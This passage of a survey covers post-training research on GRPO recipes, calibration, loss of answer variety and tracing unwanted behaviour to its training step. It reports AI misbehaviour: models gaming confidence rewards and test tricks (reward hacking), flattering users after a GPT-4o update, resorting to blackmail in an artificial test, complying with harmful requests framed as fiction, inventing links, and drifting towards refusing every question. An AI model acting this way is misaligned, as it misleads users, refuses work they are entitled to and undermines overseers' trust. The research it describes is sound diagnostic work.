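The same experiments show that the effect of one part can depend on the rest of the recipe. Developers often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the ratio ρ. When Khatri and colleagues added more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer to an early recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from ScaleRL, the final recipe, made little difference to the same model. Similarly, switching from *DAPO*'s loss to CISPO brought a large gain in the early recipe, but the two losses had similar ceilings in the final one. Khatri and colleagues kept the precise arithmetic, and it helped when they trained a much larger model.

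A few findings recur despite these differences. Liu, Liu and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues both settled on subtracting each question's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch. *DAPO* and the paper by Khatri and colleagues both report gains from removing questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. These questions have advantages of zero, so they take up space in a batch without teaching the model anything. *DAPO* replaces them with new questions, which produced its largest single improvement, from 42% to 50%. Khatri and colleagues left them out of the calculation, which raised the ceiling in their early recipe. Every group that varied the upper clipping bound found that it mattered for at least some models, although they disagreed about the best value.

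### What developers were doing in 2026

Published recipes in 2026 still differed in which parts of GRPO they kept. *To Think or Not to Think* (September) describes the original form, which divides by the standard deviation and includes a KL penalty. *Selective Latent Thinking* (May) keeps the division and the averaging over each answer but has no KL penalty. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (October) drops the division and keeps the averaging. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, drops both the division and the penalty.

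Counting such recipes would be a poor way to settle the question, because developers choose them for many reasons. The *Aryabhata 2* team removed the KL penalty because the reference copy would not fit in the memory of their two processors. That was sensible for them, but it isn't evidence that the penalty is useless. A team with more memory that copied the recipe would be leaving out the penalty without having the same reason to do so.

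*What Broke & Why*, from November, recommends Dr. GRPO's changes when answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve. Answer length is easy to monitor and worth monitoring. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with their standard batch size, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of answers were being cut off at the length limit, and it did not recover on its own. A practice that lengthens wrong answers could therefore ruin a long run even if it looked harmless in a short test.

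## Whether post-training damages calibration and variety

The studies of GRPO evaluated recipes mainly by how many problems the trained model solved. A model can improve on that score and still get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Researchers suspect that post-training also makes models overconfident in wrong answers and makes their answers too similar.

### Why the base model is an imperfect comparison

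Comparing only a base model with its final post-trained version can suggest that post-training damaged calibration or variety, but it can't show which step was responsible. Post-training often combines supervised fine-tuning, preference training (DPO or RLHF) and reinforcement learning on checkable problems, each with its own data.

Researchers also prompt the two models differently. They usually give a base model a few example questions with answers before the real question, so that it continues the pattern, but give a post-trained model the question inside a chat template. The template alone can greatly change the result, as it did for the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

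In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the template affects confident errors. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Base, with examples | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
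| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts don't support this. Without the template, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. The parameters do matter, since confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. This comparison isn't exact, because the base models' prompts included an instruction and two example questions that the post-trained models' prompts did not.

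The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In one, Mistral's base model answers more questions correctly than the post-trained version, and in another it answers fewer. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Researchers can measure calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

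A model can be perfectly calibrated and still report confidence that doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every answer, its calibration error is zero.

OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), were early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards the match was much worse. The plots cover only one model and one type of question.

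Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran a much broader test, with over 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave base and post-trained models the same prompts, each with five worked examples, which removes most of the prompting problem. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris" in some form, the confidence was 70%.

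Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. If a base model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, so pretraining should remove the error as long as the correction is easy to learn. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't, so nothing in them corrects overconfidence.

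They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This is stronger evidence against preference training than the GPT-4 plots, because the two fine-tuned models differ only in the DPO step.

Writing out a chain of reasoning can also worsen calibration, even in a base model. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers. Some of a reasoning model's miscalibration may therefore come from reasoning before it answers, regardless of how it was trained.

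Huang and colleagues followed one openly documented model, Tülu 3, through all its stages. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

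Confident errors became almost 14 times as common and confident right answers nearly four times as common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. DPO added the most errors, but supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also added some. The table is better for comparing stages than for judging any one of them, because an average token probability of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that the whole answer is right. For example, a three-token answer with each token at 95% has a total probability of only 86%.

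Which post-training step works best can also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence on mathematics before, during and after they wrote out their reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful confidence during the reasoning, for deciding when to stop early, while reinforcement learning did so at the end, for choosing among several finished answers.

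### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame such guesses on the way the field scores answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is right with probability *p* earns an average of *p* points by answering and none by admitting ignorance. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know".

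They propose taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold *t* in the question. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper says 2, apparently a slip). A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say it doesn't know. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

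Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

Pretraining also produces false answers. The same paper proves that a calibrated base model must make errors on arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to withhold those answers, but scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't reward it for doing so.

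The arithmetic behind the scoring argument is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model to test it. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model can give its best guess and add that it is unsure without lowering its score, so something else must explain why it sounds sure, perhaps raters who prefer assertive answers or the lack of any penalty for false certainty. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories for something like a biography, which can contain one small error or twenty serious ones.

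### Experiments that changed the scoring

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model could not always know the answer. One version received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence *q*, and received

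*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is highest when it reports *q* = *p*, and that reward is *p*². It therefore gains both from reporting its confidence accurately and from being right more often. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.36 if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

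| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved calibration on the trained task, where the model's accuracy rose towards its high confidence, but worsened it on the six other tasks. Changing the reward removed most of the miscalibration on the trained task and about half of it on the others, and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

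Damani and colleagues started with a badly calibrated base model, unlike those Nakkiran and colleagues tested. They asked the model to state a number, which is a different skill from producing 50 answers in the right proportions. Their right-or-wrong version was also never trained to state its confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can teach calibration than that ordinary reinforcement learning destroys it. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on the others, but this approach requires running a second large model.

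The confidence term is closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging such penalties over all thresholds produces a reward of the same form. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a single fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold.

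Some confidence rewards encourage reward hacking. Suppose the Brier term is replaced by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result (right or wrong). A model with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if it reports its confidence accurately. It can score 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of behaviour in small Qwen and Gemma models. Under some rewards, accuracy fell as the models increasingly declined to answer, which was scored as a wrong answer. A scaled-down logarithmic reward avoided the problem.

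Training a model directly with penalties for wrong answers can also make it drift towards refusing every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed how this happens. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less willing to answer, even when it would be right. As answers become rarer, the model has fewer to learn from, and the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model weakens at the same rate. In live tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped within ten training steps answering questions it could still solve.

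GRPO can make this worse by cancelling the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the model declines to answer in seven attempts out of eight, for 0 points each, and answers wrongly in the eighth. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. If the eighth answer were right, it would get +2.65. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, even if the developer wanted it to answer only when it was more than 90% sure.

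Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and report its confidence, and deciding only at deployment when to withhold an answer. Their proof does not cover ordinary Transformers, and their larger test was a single run, so it is unclear how often the collapse would occur in practice.

For preference training, Huang and colleagues tried a different repair. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and its objective always rewards a wider gap. They capped the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was unsure. After one pass over the preference data, Mistral made 1,591 confident errors with the cap and 1,630 with ordinary DPO, a reduction of only 2%. After eight passes the reduction was 35%, but mostly because ordinary DPO had become much worse by then. The cap repaired little of the damage from earlier post-training. The starting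 model, which had already been post-trained, made 1,615 confident errors, and ten passes with the cap reduced this only to 1,480.

### How preference training narrows a model's answers

Overconfidence and loss of variety are connected. When Huang and colleagues asked post-trained models the same question ten times, the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of the confident errors. People often treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign of reliability, so a model that has lost variety can seem reliable when it repeats a wrong answer.

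One cause is the preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) that raters tend to favour familiar text. They tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. If raters add a bonus for familiarity equal to α times the logarithm of the base model's probability, then among equally good answers

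new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α/β is 4, training raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to about 92%, 7% and 1%. The model then tells the same joke almost every time, even though the raters didn't ask for that. Adding more raters with the same taste would not help, because the reward would only reproduce that taste more accurately.

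Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for the probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for many answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage without probabilities and 87.2% with them. A Llama model scored 92.4% without them and 93.8% with them. If asking for a list restores some of the variety, post-training must have left at least some of it in the model.

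### Which step loses the variety

Stages of post-training other than preference training may also reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

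| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety from one main version, Instruct, but only 4% from the other, Think, probably because Think had little variety left after fine-tuning. Think's fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered about 40% of the variety that model had lost, so broader data can undo some of the loss.

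Making Think answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety, which rules out the reasoning format as the main cause. But Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and did not retrain one with a stage removed. The closest they had was RL-Zero, which skipped both fine-tuning and DPO. It kept nearly all its variety but was much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

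Other comparisons also find that post-training narrows answers, but they differ on which steps do so. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study with preregistered predictions, found that variety fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with too much or too little variety, depending on the model and the data.

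### An experiment that preserved the variety

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested supervised fine-tuning more directly. They suspected that it teaches a model which subjects to write about as well as how to respond well. Fine-tuning data covers far fewer subjects than pretraining data, so the model learns to keep to that narrower range.

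To separate the two, they pretrained models on text in which another language model had added short tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. During fine-tuning, the model saw the tags for each example answer but was almost never trained to predict them. It therefore learned to write answers from given tags, but still chose tags much as it had after pretraining. The finished model writes its own tags first and then the answer.

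They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters with and without tags, using the same number of tokens and the same compute. Each model then wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The table shows the average entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Higher entropy means the stories were more varied.

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
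|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Full method with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Full method, but no tags written before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model at the largest size, and 56% at 1 billion parameters. Using tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, gave 7.06 at that size, so most of the benefit depended on pretraining with them. For the largest models, average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) as without them (62.4%).

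The best evidence about the cause comes from another experiment, in which Springer, Advani and colleagues fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories, with 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories, but the number of topics made much less difference when the fine-tuning used tags. Since the sets were the same size, this shows that narrow data is enough to make a model's answers narrow, even without preference training.

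The method requires tagging the pretraining data, so it is not a simple fix for existing models. The same language model wrote the tags, labelled the stories' features and judged their quality, so its biases could have influenced all three. The researchers also did not apply DPO or RLHF after fine-tuning, and either might narrow the answers again.

### When less variety is the aim

Post-training is meant to remove variety that comes from wrong answers, as when a base model gives five different answers to the same sum. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was harmless in this way by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. The share that remained was 38% on another set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on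 following precise instructions.

Stories have no correct answer, so no such check exists for them. A judging model preferred the stories of both post-trained Olmo 3 versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 attempts at a story by the post-trained models contained the equivalent of only about 2.6 distinct stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. Post-training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but may not help a teacher whose whole class asks the model for ideas. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, and that loss is harder to justify as the removal of bad answers.

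Less varied answers also hurt performance on tasks with a single right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical. On a programming test, Think solved 87.7% of problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. But with 16 attempts at each problem, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

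## Tracing unwanted behaviour to the training step that caused it

Karouzos and colleagues could see at which stage of training Olmo 3's answers lost their variety because its developers had published a copy of the model from every stage. Most investigations start with less information. Users or testers notice that a finished model does something unwanted, and the developer has to work backwards through hundreds of training choices to find the one responsible.

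The weakest evidence of a cause is that the behaviour appeared soon after a change to training. A better test is to remove the suspected part, retrain and see whether the behaviour goes away. Replacing the part with an alternative can reveal causes that removal misses. The evidence is stronger still if a fix aimed at one suspected cause stops the behaviour and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

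Knowing when a behaviour first appeared can at least narrow the search to one training stage. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* compared copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from before and after the DPO stage of training. When a harmful request included a formatting instruction, the earlier copy refused and the later one complied, so DPO was the stage to examine.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the Gemini models' safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and few from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that this may not be true of other models or of future versions of Gemini. Even where it is true, each stage contains many practices, any of which could have caused a given trait.

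### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

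The update combined several changes intended to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

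OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Its later account is more detailed but less definite about the cause.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. The combined model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, and the company released the model because users had responded well. It has since promised to test for flattery and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

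The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it mainly measured whether they liked the model. The new reward also favoured answers that users liked, so flattery would have improved both the reward and the trial results.

Testing changes one at a time also misses harm that appears only when changes are combined. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.94 to 0.81. Suppose two changes to the recipe each raise that share by 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins, by 0.88 to 0.82. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.83 to 0.82, and training starts to favour flattery.

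The rollback undid every change at once. Together with the timing, it is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it can't show which change was responsible. To fully separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight models, one for each combination, and measure flattery in all of them. In its account, OpenAI reports no such comparison and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up reward is only a suspected cause.

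### Goblins in ChatGPT

A case a year later produced better evidence, partly because the unwanted behaviour could be measured by counting words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but references to creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

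OpenAI then looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. This did not yet show that training was the cause, because Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which might bring out goblins even in a model that had never been rewarded for mentioning them.

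During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each task, some with creature words and some without. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare their scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were.

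A reward for Nerdy answers could explain why the model mentioned goblins in those answers, but OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, and goblins appeared in ordinary responses too. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they were much rarer without it. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones.

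The behaviour may also have passed from one model to the next, since developers reuse models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less, but only because users could no longer choose Nerdy, so the fall is evidence about the prompt, not the training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's withdrawal, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

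That increase fits the idea that the habit was already in the model and its data. A decisive test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI reports no such test, so its evidence is the reward's scores and the parallel rise in the two settings.

### From a behaviour back to the training examples

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's audit because they don't have the company's data or rewards. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, publishes its training data, its recipes and copies of its models from each stage of training. In September 2026 it described how researchers at Goodfire had used these to trace a loss of safety to individual training examples.

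The examples are in Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of answers for preference training, each with one chosen answer and one rejected. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from these pairs before anyone trained on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal signals into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as refusing a request. The method has four steps:

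1. Run every answer through the language model and record which features respond.
2. Group the features that tend to respond together, so that each group represents a broader concept.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Otherwise the grouping would already contain the result.
4. For each concept and each group of pairs, calculate how much more often the concept appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and compare this with all the other pairs.

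If *u* is the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer on some concept, the last step computes

signal = average *u* inside the group − average *u* outside it

Suppose that among requests for dangerous help in a fictional setting, refusals appear in 20% of chosen answers and 60% of rejected ones, so *u* averages −0.4. In the rest of the data, refusals are slightly more common in chosen answers, and *u* averages +0.05. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a signal of −0.45, so training on these pairs should make the model much less likely to refuse such requests. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, which would make many features respond to them more often. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only signals that had the same sign in both halves.

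To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. For broad concepts, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each one changed. For behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, they accounted for 58%. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts answers to unfamiliar questions.

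The preference data taught the model some behaviours that nobody would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and nearby fish die from the smell. The chosen answers told the story in vivid detail, while the rejected ones politely declined. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also praised people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, and when asked about sensitive subjects it gave many more web links, nearly all of them invented.

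A more serious group of pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. Ai2 reports that these pairs partly explain why Olmo became less safe after preference training.

Finding suspicious examples does not prove that they did the damage, so Bhalla and colleagues trained models again with the suspected lesson blocked. One way is to leave the examples out. Another, called reward shaping, keeps the data and corrects the score:

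new score = old score − λ*s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Preference training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/β), so the correction multiplies it by a further exp(−λ*s*/β). If λ*s*/β is 0.7, the correction roughly halves the answer's probability relative to the alternatives.

They tried these repairs on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two of them Olmo models. Ordinary DPO had made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although it had also reduced refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping most consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without bringing back refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. Filtering could only keep a model from learning to comply with harmful requests, whereas a larger λ could train it to refuse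 them. Because the repair targeted one concept and the harm shrank, this is much better evidence of a cause than anything OpenAI published about flattery or goblins.

The repairs worked less well on narrow behaviours. In tests on four of these, including the praise for bad physics and the invented links, the best repair lowered the average rate each time, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO. Repairs could also change behaviours they weren't aimed at. When the researchers tried to stop a model from learning to overuse one kind of formatting, such as bold text, it often used less of other kinds as well, because many of their measures detected a general tendency to decorate text.

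Bhalla and colleagues also tested the method on a cause they had planted. They altered 5% of the training examples to teach the model to talk about goblins, and it then did so in about half its answers on a standard set of tests. All the repairs they tried reduced how often it mentioned goblins. Deleting the offending words during training was less effective against traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which don't depend on particular words. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so tests by other groups would be more convincing.

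The researchers deleted questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They searched the supervised fine-tuning data and found a much larger group of similar stories. The model had probably learned to write them at that earlier stage, and other preference pairs then strengthened the tendency.

### When removing the suspect data changes nothing

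A removal test can fail to detect that a practice causes unwanted behaviour when something else in the training has the same effect. In the 50-layer image network, batch normalisation and Mixup partly masked each other's effects in this way.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, gives an example involving fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash had three traits that Olmo 3 lacked. It expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, it doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly artificial test.

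The researchers fine-tuned several copies of the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 questions from Olmo's fine-tuning data, but with answers written by different "teacher" models. The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers (the "student") doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. These traits largely disappeared when the student was trained on the answers in Olmo's own data, which two other models had written. Tests with two more teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, showed the same pattern, and the students' scores tended to follow their teachers'.

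Since the questions were identical, the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, however, decreased when the researchers switched from Gemini's questions to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on who had written the answers.

They then looked for the answers that mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 questions, one of the teachers had mentioned a date in its answer. The table shows the results of treating these questions differently from the rest.

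| Questions with a date in the answer | All other questions | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |

The first two rows show that the answers about dates can switch the problem on and off, but someone who ran only the test in the last row would conclude that they had nothing to do with it. The results for blackmail were similar, with 540 questions that had led a teacher model to role-play.

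Dropping the questions leaves the model with little guidance about dates, so it relies on what it can infer from the other 93% of the answers, which came from the same teacher. Those answers may contain signs of the same doubt that are too faint for a filter to catch, or they may suggest a general kind of assistant that would have such doubts. The researchers could not tell which. Replacing the answers gives the model hundreds of examples of how to treat a date, so it doesn't have to infer this from the other answers.

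A successful replacement does not prove that the original answers were the only source of the trait, because seven hundred good examples might correct a fault that came from somewhere else. Dropping the examples tests whether the behaviour depends on them when everything else stays the same. A developer who wants to get rid of the trait mostly needs to know whether answers to those questions can control it, which is what replacing the answers tests.

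The evidence on dates is less noisy than the evidence on blackmail. When the researchers mixed the two teachers' answers at random, doubts about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as they should if Gemini's answers caused them. But nearly every replacement the researchers tried changed the amount of blackmail, including one that affected fewer than 1% of the questions, and they seem to have run each condition only once.

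Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its low score may reflect a lack of ability. This is less of a problem for the main comparison, because the Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail.

A trait that persists after developers filter the fine-tuning data may still come from that data, and changing the teacher model may be easier than finding every example that carries the trait. A team that trains a good trait into one model, for example by reinforcement learning, can also pass it on to later models by fine-tuning them on that model's answers.

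### Reward hacking that spread

Developers can sometimes repair a behaviour by changing only the prompt that the model sees during training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about several tricks for making faulty programs pass their tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to use the tricks, and it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to them.

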